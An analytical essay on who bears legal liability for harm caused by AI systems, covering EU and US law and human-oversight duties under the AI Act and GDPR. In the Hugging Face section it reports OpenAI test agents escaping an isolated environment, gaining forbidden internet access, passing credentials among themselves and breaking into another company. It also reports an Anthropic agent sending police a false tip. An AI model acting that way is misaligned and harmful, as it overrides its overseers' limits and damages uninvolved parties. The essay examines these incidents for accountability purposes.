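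Facts that suggest discrimination can be hard to get. In 2012 the Court of Justice considered the case of Galina Meister, a software developer whom a German company had twice rejected without an interview. The court held that she had no right to learn whether the company had hired someone else, or why. But it added that a national court may take a complete refusal to provide information into account when deciding whether to presume discrimination. An employer that refuses to say anything about its screening software therefore risks having a court presume that it discriminated.

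Equality law can also compensate people who would have been rejected anyway. In Germany, such an applicant can receive up to three months' salary for the discrimination itself, which is up to €9,000 for a job that pays €3,000 a month. This avoids much of the difficulty of picking out the 15 older applicants from the 55, because all 55 might claim something for having faced an unfair procedure.

Applicants usually sue the employer or the bank. National law largely determines whether they can also sue the vendor. European courts have not yet had a case like Mobley v. Workday, in which a judge treated the vendor as the employers' agent.

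### The abandoned AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to complement the Product Liability Directive. It would have made claims based on fault easier, without creating strict liability. The Commission gave discrimination in recruitment as an example of such a claim.

The main proposal was a presumption about causation. A claimant would have had to show that:

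- the defendant had broken a duty meant to prevent this kind of damage;
- the breach had probably influenced what the AI system produced, or failed to produce;
- that output, or the lack of one, had caused the damage.

The court would then have presumed that the breach led to the output, unless the defendant rebutted this. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and presumed a breach if a company refused.

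If a vendor had never tested its hiring software for age bias, a rejected applicant would no longer have had to prove exactly how this omission lowered her score, which is the part of the case that applicants are least able to prove. She would still have had to prove the omission, and that she was rejected because of the low score. The proposal was thus fairly modest, and its presumption would not have helped an applicant whom the employer would have turned down anyway.

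The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the withdrawal to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

The argument resumed after AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. In a European Parliament debate on 22 October, Alex Agius Saliba of the Socialists and Democrats called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a law that also covers the development and testing of AI. She argued that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovation, and that its maker has to pay for the damage. OpenAI's Sam Altman has also suggested liability rules for companies whose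 models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

The centre-right opposed new rules. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member who had led the Parliament's work on the July amendments, said that the AI Act was already a full rulebook and that Europe needed less regulation. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, has also repeatedly said that the Act is sufficient for the risks from AI agents, as Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

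Nobody knows yet how many victims the new product liability rules will leave without compensation, because those rules are only about to start and the Act's high-risk duties have not started either. That is a reasonable argument for waiting, but the Act cannot fill this gap however well authorities enforce it, because it doesn't compensate anyone.

The Hugging Face incident also exposes a gap in the Product Liability Directive. Only natural persons can claim compensation under the directive, and only for products that someone has put on the market or into service. A company attacked by another company's experimental model would have to rely on national law, and probably prove fault. Reviving the 2022 proposal could make fault easier to prove, but it would not make developers liable without fault, as the comparison with phone chargers implies they should be.

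### Should developers or deployers bear the cost?

This dispute reflects a more general question about who should pay when AI causes harm. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because this gives them a reason to prevent it.

The developer can usually prevent harm from a flaw in a model at the lowest cost. Suppose a vendor sells hiring software to 500 employers, and testing it for age bias and correcting it costs the vendor €200,000. If each employer ran its own test for €5,000, the total would be €2.5 million, and the smaller employers would have too few applicants to detect bias. But the vendor cannot cheaply prevent an employer from choosing an unfair cut-off or using the software for a job it was not designed for, while the employer can avoid those mistakes at almost no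 cost.

A small employer that deploys AI has to accept the contract a large developer offers, so making only deployers liable would give the developer too little reason to be careful. In theory, employers that had to pay for every harm would insist that developers test their models or cover the losses, and it might then not matter which of them the law makes liable. If only developers were liable, employers would have less reason to check how they use the software, because they would never pay for the harm.

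Either the developer or the organisation using its system may be better able to pay. A bank or hospital is normally solvent, insured and easy to sue locally, while its software may come from a start-up with few assets. But a small shop may use a tool from one of the world's richest companies. Insurance can help, but Jones Day reports that insurers are already factoring the new directive into their premiums and tightening their conditions.

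Developers and deployers also hold different information. The European Union justifies the directive's presumptions by saying that manufacturers have expert knowledge and are better informed than the people they injure. Developers do know more about how a model works, which is a strong reason to make them disclose evidence. But the deployer often has the records of who was accepted and rejected, as in the Workday case.

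These considerations favour letting the victim claim the whole amount from any responsible company and leaving the companies to divide the bill, as both the GDPR and the Product Liability Directive do. A company with 5% of the blame may then have to pay everything if the others are bankrupt. That is unfair to the company, but otherwise the victim, who has none of the blame, would bear the loss.

The objection is strongest for small developers, whom one large claim could ruin. Under the directive, a manufacturer that uses a small company's software can agree not to recover compensation from that company, but an injured person can still sue the company directly.

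Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop and supply it outside any commercial activity. Without this exemption, a volunteer who published some code could be liable for injuries caused by a product he had never heard of. If a company builds that code into a product and sells it, the company is liable for defects in the code. Holding the company liable is defensible because it chose the component and could have tested it, but it may be a five-person start-up with nobody from whom to recover the damages it pays.

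The exemption is less clear for large companies that give away AI models. The directive covers software that a company supplies free as part of its business, including software supplied in return for personal data that the company uses for more than security or compatibility. A company that releases a free model to attract customers to its paid services may therefore be liable, and courts will have to decide how closely the model and those services must be connected.

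## Can a developer say that the AI acted on its own?

Many people harmed by an AI agent can win compensation only by proving that someone was careless. The developer may reply that no employee chose the harmful act or even knew about it, because the system acted without instructions. Philosophers discussed a version of this argument long before companies had much reason to use it.

### The responsibility gap

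In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines could cause harm for which nobody is responsible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. A learning machine changes its behaviour through experience, so its maker and its user may be unable to control or predict what it does.
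3. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
4. So when such a machine causes harm, there may be nobody who is responsible.

Matthias applied this to legal liability as well as moral blame. He thought society had to either give up these machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close.

The second step is weaker than it looks, because a developer can often predict how a system will behave overall without predicting any single action. Suppose tests show that an agent exceeds its permissions in one task out of 100,000. If a million customers each give it ten tasks a day, the developer should expect about 100 violations a day, but it cannot tell which customers they will affect. The developer also controls what the agent can access and whether anyone can stop it. Matthias's point still holds for kinds of failure so rare or new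 that no test reveals them.

The first step is also open to question. A drunk driver may have little control over the car at the moment of a crash, but we blame him because he chose to drink and drive. Similarly, a developer that releases an agent it knows to be unreliable is responsible for that choice. This reply does not apply to a developer that tested its agent thoroughly and had good reason to think it safe, and perhaps nobody deserves blame in that case. The philosopher Peter Königs asked in 2022 why that would be a problem, since nobody is to blame for many other accidents either. One answer is that the harm, unlike damage from a lightning strike, came from a risk that the developer chose to impose on other people in the hope of profit. That is a reason to make the developer pay compensation even if it did nothing wrong.

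Someone could also accept responsibility in advance. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a senior officer agree to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Agreeing to take the blame does not make a person blameworthy, and a company could pay a junior manager to be its scapegoat. But the arrangement provides somebody who has to explain what happened and face consequences, which is all that accountability in Bovens's sense requires. Companies can make similar promises to their customers. In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) asks whether Visa, which is developing shopping agents with OpenAI, will take responsibility when an agent buys something the customer does not want.

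Strict liability does not depend on blame. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) gives the example of a tiger, whose owner in many places has to pay for any injury it causes, even if he took precautions and could not control what the tiger wanted. If the law imposes strict liability for the kind of harm an AI system causes, victims could still receive compensation even if all of Matthias's premises are true of that system. Where the law does not, his argument is more of a threat to their compensation.

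### Chatbots and search summaries

In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about flights to his grandmother's funeral. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy, which was on another page of its website, did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay.

In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay a passenger, Jake Moffatt, about C$812, including interest and fees. The airline had argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told him. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Those words are Rivers's summary of the airline's position, though people often attribute them to the airline. He rejected that position because the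 chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

Moffatt won his claim for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The decision did not impose strict liability, and it does not bind other courts.

In June 2026 a court in Munich held Google liable for its AI Overviews, the summaries its search engine writes in response to queries. Google could not avoid liability by arguing that users can check the information or that they know not to trust AI blindly. According to Schneier, the court considered the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities", and therefore Google's own statements.

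Schneier calculates that if 10% of the summaries contain mistakes, Google could be publishing 16,000 faulty ones every second. This assumes that each of its more than five trillion searches a year produces a summary, so the true figure is lower, but there would still be far too many summaries for employees to check. Google therefore lacks the kind of control over each summary that Matthias had in mind, but the court still held it liable. The ruling may be overturned on appeal.

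These cases were fairly easy, because each company had chosen to give the public information through its software. Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent does something to a stranger that its developer never wanted. Schneier thinks the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, just as a company is bound by contracts that its human agents sign. But employers are often not liable when an employee pursues purely private ends, which judges have long called "a frolic of his own", and a developer could claim that its software did the same. The American Law Institute's influential *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006) avoids this problem by classifying a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it.

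### California's ban on the autonomy defence

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added this rule to the state's Civil Code as section 1714.46, with effect from January 2026.

California's ban on this argument was mostly a precaution. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) reports no example of a defendant winning with it, but cites Air Canada's attempt to use it. The technology association TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts might read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final law meets that objection by letting defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

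Suppose a landlord in California tells an AI agent to cut a building's energy bills. The agent turns off the heating during a frost, and a burst pipe ruins a tenant's furniture. The landlord cannot defend himself by saying that the agent made the decision. But he can still argue that:

- the pipe was corroded and would have burst anyway;
- nobody could reasonably have expected the agent to turn the heating off completely;
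- the agent's developer had promised that it would never do so without approval.

The second argument partly restores the autonomy defence, because an agent's unpredictability is evidence that the harm was unforeseeable. But courts usually ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. The landlord would probably struggle on that test, because frozen pipes are an obvious danger of giving software control of the heating.

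The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supports the bill, acknowledged that it does not make a plaintiff's case easier to prove. The tenant still has to show that the landlord was careless, or sue under a law that does not require proof of carelessness.

### Electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a different solution, which was to make the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" in the long run, responsible for repairing the damage they cause. Companies have rights and debts although they have no minds, so the idea was not absurd. A robot could own money or carry insurance, and a victim could claim against that without proving which human was at fault. The Parliament also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

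More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics opposed electronic personhood in an open letter in 2018. One objection is that manufacturers could use personhood to limit what they pay. If a robot with €10,000 in its account causes €60,000 of damage, the victim loses €50,000 unless somebody else is liable. The legislature could require €60,000 of insurance, but that insurance would protect the victim just as well if the manufacturer took out the policy and the robot had no legal personhood.

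The Commission did not adopt the idea. An expert group it appointed concluded in 2019 that AI systems did not need legal personality, because existing people and organisations could and should answer for the harm. In 2020 the Parliament itself agreed that legal personality was unnecessary. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes the legal scholar Michael Duffy, who fears that personhood could let those who profited from AI escape liability for its harms.

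### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking abilities. This is a hard case for the view that developers should answer for what their agents do. There is no sign that any employee told the agents to attack the company. Hugging Face had no part in the test and was not a customer who had accepted the risks. OpenAI called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident" and said its AI had escaped from an environment that was supposed to be isolated (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

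Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, used OpenAI's own disclosures to work out what its staff knew and decided over 64 days:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI learned | What it decided |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent was posting on a message board, and there had been forbidden internet access | Not to shut anything down |
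| 27 June | A monitoring alert led staff to about 1,200 agents that were exchanging messages, including credentials | That the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Another alert revealed that someone or something had gained administrator-level access to an internal tool | To make partial fixes and resume the tests on 7 July |
| 19–20 July | After a further alert, OpenAI confirmed that its models had been involved in the attack of 10–13 July | To shut down the research models on 23 July and stop training on 25 July |

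Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that it was responsible. By then Hugging Face had also contacted the FBI, according to a Reuters report that *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites. On 29 July OpenAI found one last copy still running.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues argue that calling the agents "rogue" or "misaligned" gives OpenAI a defence, because it directs attention to the software's behaviour and away from management. They see what happened as ordinary failures of safeguards, for which a company can be held accountable. The best evidence for this is OpenAI's decision to resume the tests on 7 July after only partial fixes, when it already knew that its controls had failed. The decision in May is less damning, since forbidden internet access does not necessarily lead to an attack on another company.

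The claim that the outputs of AI models are "simply the result" of human processes and decisions goes too far. OpenAI's staff decided to continue a test, which is different from deciding to attack Hugging Face. But an investigator can ask whether it was reasonable to continue the test without first settling how much independence the agents had.

There is little outside evidence on whether those decisions were reasonable. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a report on the incident in August, but it did not assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well the company had investigated itself. (OpenAI has since dismissed three researchers who, according to Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, had raised concerns about its internal processes.)

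OpenAI told the Associated Press that it takes misalignment seriously, has strengthened its safeguards, and has published detailed technical and independent reports. It also complained that California was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That last point could hurt OpenAI in a negligence case, because a problem the whole industry knows about is foreseeable.

Other companies have the problem too. In October, Anthropic disclosed that one of its internal agents had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic had apparently discovered this months later while reviewing old logs. The White House then ordered Anthropic and other leading developers to disclose all such incidents immediately and help those affected. Kahn describes the order as the closest the Trump administration had come to imposing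 a binding duty on these developers.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

On 29 September, the public interest group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California court. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke state laws on computer access and fraud, partly by switching off the agents' safeguards against hacking and giving them tasks that they could not solve as intended (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants an injunction against unauthorised access to other people's computers.

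The claim depends on knowledge. LASST argues that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this with actual knowledge or "willful blindness" (deliberately avoiding finding out). For the first argument, a court must accept that software can know something and that its knowledge counts as the company's. The second needs evidence only about people, such as the alerts in June and July, but LASST would have to connect what staff knew about misbehaviour inside OpenAI to an attack outside it.

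LASST also has to show that it has a right to sue. It relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. LASST says it had to divert work and resources to respond to the incident. The state's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a medical association in 2023. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls the case meritless.

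California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, does not have this difficulty, since he sues on the state's behalf. On 16 November he accused OpenAI of deceiving the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security. OpenAI can contest this, since AB 316 leaves foreseeability open. Neither suit appears to have reached a ruling by early December 2026.

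The agents' goal may matter in both cases, because they were trying to do well in a test that OpenAI had set. Even if a court compared them to human employees, OpenAI would find it difficult to argue that they had gone off on a frolic of their own, since they were doing the job they had been given, although by means that OpenAI had not approved.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues also list official inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and individual attorneys general in states including Alabama, Montana and Florida. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology.

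### Proposals for new liability rules

If an agent causes harm that reasonable care could not have prevented, a negligence claim fails and the victim bears the loss. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework for such cases. A developer may defeat a negligence claim by arguing that its agents are impossible to control, but the same argument gives legislators a good reason to impose strict liability.

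US courts impose strict liability for "ultrahazardous" activities such as blasting, which remain dangerous however careful people are. Porcaro would add advanced AI, because nobody can fully eliminate the risk it creates for digital infrastructure. But the usual modern test requires a significant risk of physical harm, and data theft may not count as physical harm. The law professor Ryan Calo also thinks courts are generally unlikely to impose strict liability on AI developers under current law, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

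On 1 October, US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking under both civil and criminal law, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Hawley had argued for such legislation at a hearing the day before, which put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

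A week later, Democratic Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. An earlier Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would apply product liability to AI systems. None of these bills had become law by early December, and any still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

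The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns for limits on powerful AI, has drafted a model bill for strict liability. It would apply only to developers of the largest general-purpose models, and only after a catastrophe such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage. The Hugging Face incident would fall far below that threshold, since the stolen data reportedly consisted of answers to a test. A company could therefore have many near misses without paying under this bill.

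OpenAI has supported moving the law in the opposite direction. Fortune (2026) reported in April 2026 that the company was backing an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would shield leading developers from liability for some disasters, including ones that kill or seriously injure 100 or more people. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) notes that the protection would apply only if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Victims of these disasters would therefore get nothing from a developer that had only been careless. The liability rules that Sam Altman has suggested for autonomous cyberattacks would also do little for victims who still had to prove recklessness.

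Kahn warns that strict liability might not work and could curtail open-source AI. Developers who publish a model for anyone to download cannot recall it or monitor its use, so they could face unlimited claims they cannot prevent. He adds that strict liability might push AI companies into their customers' markets. A developer that has to pay for its customers' mistakes may well prefer to do the work itself.

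### Agents with no identifiable owner

Every proposal so far needs a defendant. P. A. Lopez (2026) points out in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that California knew whom to sue in the Hugging Face case because the agents belonged to OpenAI. Lopez, who runs the advocacy group AI Rights Institute, imagines an agent that copies itself to a rented server and pays for it from a cryptocurrency wallet that only the agent controls. Nobody has documented such an agent yet, but Lopez sees no technical obstacle to one.

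Even with an agent like this, somebody trained the model, somebody started the agent, and a hosting company is renting it a server. A court could hold the person who started it liable for letting it escape, much as the owner of an escaped tiger may remain liable for what the animal does. Agent identifiers could help to find that person, unless the agent or its operator had removed them. The hosting company is easier to find and can switch the server off. It would be harsh to make the company pay for harm it knew nothing about, but reasonable to hold it liable if it ignored a warning.

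If nobody can trace the person who started the agent, the victim is in a similar position to someone injured by a hit-and-run driver. EU countries must have a body that compensates people injured by unidentified vehicles, usually with money from motor insurers. The compensation fund that the European Parliament suggested in 2017 could do the same for people harmed by AI. If developers paid for the fund through a levy, those that kept control of their agents would subsidize those that did not, unless the levy depended on each company's safety record.

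## What does the law demand when it requires human oversight?

The AI Act tries to prevent harm by requiring people to oversee high-risk systems while they are in use. Article 14 covers what providers must build into these systems, and Article 26 covers whom deployers must assign to oversee them. The July 2026 amendments changed neither article.

Suppose a company receives 1,200 applications for a group of similar jobs. It uses a vendor's tool that reads each CV, scores it from 0 to 100 and recommends rejecting the 900 applicants who score below 60. The vendor is the provider, the company is the deployer, and a recruiter oversees the tool. We assume the Act's duties for such tools already apply.

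### What the provider must build

The first paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, including through a suitable interface. The Act does not define "effectively". A screen that shows only a score and an "approve" button would let the recruiter take part in the decision but give her no means of judging the score.

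Under the second paragraph, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, whether they arise from the intended use or from foreseeable misuse. For example, the vendor may sell its tool for ranking applicants but know that busy recruiters will treat a low rank as a rejection. Oversight is particularly important for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. The vendor therefore can't leave a known age bias in its model and rely on the recruiter to catch it.

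Under the third paragraph, oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The provider can build a measure into the system or identify one for the deployer to carry out. The vendor might program the tool so that nobody can confirm a rejection without opening the CV, and instruct employers to have a second recruiter check a random sample. The vendor has to identify both measures before selling the tool. A contract that merely makes customers responsible for human oversight would not be enough.

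Punzi and colleagues have turned the Act's technical requirements into 488 questions for makers of recruitment tools, including one about the stage at which a person oversees the process. These tools usually extract information from a CV before scoring it. If a tool misreads a two-column CV and loses five years of experience, the score will be wrong even though the scoring worked as intended. A recruiter who sees only the extracted summary can't notice the mistake, so she needs the original CV.

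### The five abilities

The fourth paragraph lists five things the system must enable its overseers to do. The right-hand column gives our suggestions for the CV tool.

| Article 14(4) | The overseer must be able to | What the CV tool might need |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Error rates for different groups and languages, and a warning if the rejection rate suddenly changes |
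| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Training with deliberately wrong scores, and a screen that shows the CV before the score |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | An explanation of what lowered a score, and of whether 58 is meaningfully worse than 60 |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A way to move a rejected applicant to the shortlist |
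| (e) | Intervene in the system or stop it safely | A control that halts scoring and holds back unsent rejections |

The provider has to ensure these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". This is sensible, because a CV tool doesn't need the same emergency controls as an insulin pump, but it also lets providers argue that an expensive feature was unnecessary.

The vendor must enable the recruiter to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on the tool, but a recruiter who knows about the bias may still over-rely on the tool. AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for supervising AI, suggests in a non-binding guide that providers include a "forced error" mode. In this mode, a system for granting public aid might propose an amount that does not fit a family's income, and the official should notice and correct it. AESIA would allow this mode only in test environments, because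 a deliberate error in a live system could harm someone.

Explanations can also mislead. Punzi and colleagues warn that they may be unreliable if another company's general-purpose model generates them. The explanation for an applicant's low score might be a lack of leadership experience when the real cause was something else. The recruiter would then have a plausible reason to trust a score she should have questioned.

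Overseers must be able to override the system "in any particular situation". A tool that let recruiters change only borderline scores would probably not comply, because the applicant with the worst mistake in her file may have a score of 20, well below the borderline.

Stopping the tool in a safe state takes more thought than simply switching it off. Suppose the tool has scored 400 applications when the recruiter notices that it treats every foreign degree as missing. A stop button prevents further mistakes but does not correct the existing scores. Punzi and colleagues ask providers what happens to cases that the system processed before it was stopped. Here, the safe response would be to hold all 400 applications until someone has checked them.

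### Two people for a biometric match

The fifth paragraph adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

The word "separately" matters. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one false match in a hundred. But if the second checker sees the first one's answer and always agrees with it, the second check adds nothing, and both will still confirm one in ten.

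The two-person check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police and border agencies are among the most important users of this technology, so the exception could remove much of the rule's practical effect.

Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, police who search recorded footage for a face still may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the match. When they search for a particular suspect or convicted person, they also need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority within 48 hours at the latest. They do not need this authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence.

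### Whom the employer must appoint

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The Act does not define these terms either, but they are fairly easy to apply to the recruiter:

- **Competence** means that she understands both the job and the scores. An IT technician may know the tool well but be unable to tell whether an unusual career suits the post.
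- **Training** should cover this particular tool, including the kinds of CV that it handles badly.
- **Authority** means that she can put a rejected applicant back on the shortlist, even if her manager wants to fill the jobs quickly.
- **Support** presumably includes enough time, and access to someone who can answer technical questions.

Time may be the hardest of these to provide. If the recruiter has one eight-hour day to review 900 recommended rejections, she can spend 32 seconds on each. Five minutes on each would take 75 hours, or almost two working weeks. The Act sets no minimum review time, but an employer that allowed 32 seconds would struggle to show that it had supported her properly.

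These requirements are stricter than the Act's general rule on staff knowledge. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the July amendments, requires companies to take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", but not to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. An employer could satisfy that rule with a short online course and still breach Article 26 by appointing an overseer who does not understand the tool.

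The employer remains free to organise its own staff, so it could appoint one recruiter, a team or an outside specialist. If it uses the tool to screen its own employees for promotion, it must first tell them and their representatives.

### What would count as a breach?

No authority has enforced these duties yet, because they have not started to apply. On the wording of the Act, the vendor would probably be in breach if:

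- the tool sent rejections automatically and offered no way to stop them;
- the recruiter could see a score but not the CV or any explanation;
- the instructions left out a known weakness, such as poor accuracy on CVs translated from another language.

The employer would probably be in breach if it appointed a trainee who was not allowed to change anything, gave the recruiter no training, or switched off a review step that the instructions required.

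A harder case is a trained recruiter who has enough time and authority but approves every recommendation anyway. Article 14 concerns what overseers are able to do, and Article 26(2) concerns their competence, training, authority and support. Neither expressly requires the recruiter to examine each CV. If the vendor's instructions required this, the employer would clearly be in breach, because it must ensure that its staff use the tool as instructed.

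The outcome may therefore depend on the vendor's instructions. Vendors have a commercial reason to keep these undemanding, since customers buy the tools to save time. But a vendor that leaves out a necessary check risks breaching its own duty to make effective oversight possible.

Authorities will need evidence of what the recruiter did. AESIA recommends that the system record both its proposal and the person's final decision. If the record shows that she accepted all 900 recommendations within an hour, the employer will find it hard to argue that she oversaw the system.

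### In the loop and on the loop

People often describe human oversight as having a human "in the loop" or "on the loop", although Article 14 uses neither term. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define the two terms by what happens if the person does nothing. A human in the loop is a necessary part of the process, so the process produces no decision unless she acts. A human on the loop watches a process that produces decisions by default, and can prevent or change them.

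The recruiter is in the loop if the CV tool sends no rejection until she approves it. She is on the loop if it sends all 900 at midnight unless she intervenes. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. The difference is easy to overlook because she may use the same screen and buttons in both roles, but if she is ill that day, the rejections go out only when she is on the loop.

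Baum and Laux divide the second role by timing. The recruiter might watch the tool in real time, or examine its results every week and adjust it. She might also set limits in advance, such as forbidding it to reject anyone with the required licence. Weekly reviews can improve the tool for future applicants but come too late for someone who has already received a rejection, unless the company holds back its decisions until the review.

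AESIA usually recommends keeping a human in the loop for high-risk systems because harm to people's rights may be difficult to reverse. Baum and Laux instead argue that legal oversight is by nature a role on the loop, and that a good overseer in that role may protect people better than someone who approves every case.

Part of this disagreement is about what "on the loop" means. AESIA uses the term for reviewing decisions after the system has carried them out, while Baum and Laux also use it for stopping a decision before it takes effect. Both sides could accept holding the rejections for two days while a recruiter checks them.

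Baum and Laux are right that approving a decision is different from overseeing the system that proposed it. A recruiter who clicks "approve" 900 times is in the loop, because nothing happens without her, but she is an overseer only if she is prepared and able to spot mistakes. Their view that an overseer must act from outside the decision process fits the Act less well. Article 14 expressly mentions systems that make recommendations for people to decide on, so its drafters probably expected that the same person would often be both decision-maker and overseer.

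Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles but warn of a conflict, because she would have to criticise a process she helps run. One solution is to have a colleague look for patterns across many decisions, for example by comparing the pass rates of older and younger applicants each month.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation gives online recruitment without any human intervention as one example. The Court of Justice treats this right as a general prohibition, so a company may be in breach even if nobody has objected.

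A company may fully automate the decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

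An employer cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR simply by having someone approve automated results, according to guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018. Human involvement must be more than a token gesture. It must come from someone who considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. A recruiter who approves every score without reading the CVs therefore leaves the decision solely automated, and she also fails to provide effective oversight under the AI Act.

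The two laws can still lead to different results. Suppose the recruiter reads the 100 rejected CVs closest to the cut-off and a random sample of 50 others. At five minutes each, this takes 12.5 hours instead of 75. It might be effective oversight under the AI Act, because she would examine the most doubtful cases and have a good chance of noticing a widespread fault. But nobody has looked at the other 750 applications, so those rejections are solely automated and the employer needs one of the three exceptions.

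The most plausible justification is that automation is necessary for a contract. The authorities' guidelines suggest that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might be able to use this justification to draw up a shortlist automatically. An employer that could read all its rejected CVs in 75 hours has a much weaker case.

Baum and Laux think Article 22 is the weaker safeguard because its wording concerns whether a human took part, not whether that person was effective. The 2018 guidelines make the difference smaller than the wording suggests. Article 22 also has the advantage of giving each applicant a right she can enforce in court, whereas under Article 14 she can only complain to an authority.

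#### The SCHUFA ruling

The SCHUFA ruling (C-634/21) of December 2023 established that a credit score can itself be an automated decision. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the credit bureau SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that it only supplied scores while its customers made the decisions.

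The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The judges were concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank would be unable to because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

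The same reasoning could apply to the CV tool if employers almost always reject applicants with low scores. But SCHUFA compiled its scores for its own business and was responsible for the data, whereas a hiring vendor often processes applications on the employer's behalf. The employer would then normally be responsible for the automated decision. The ruling is most likely to affect vendors that build their own candidate profiles and sell the scores to many employers.

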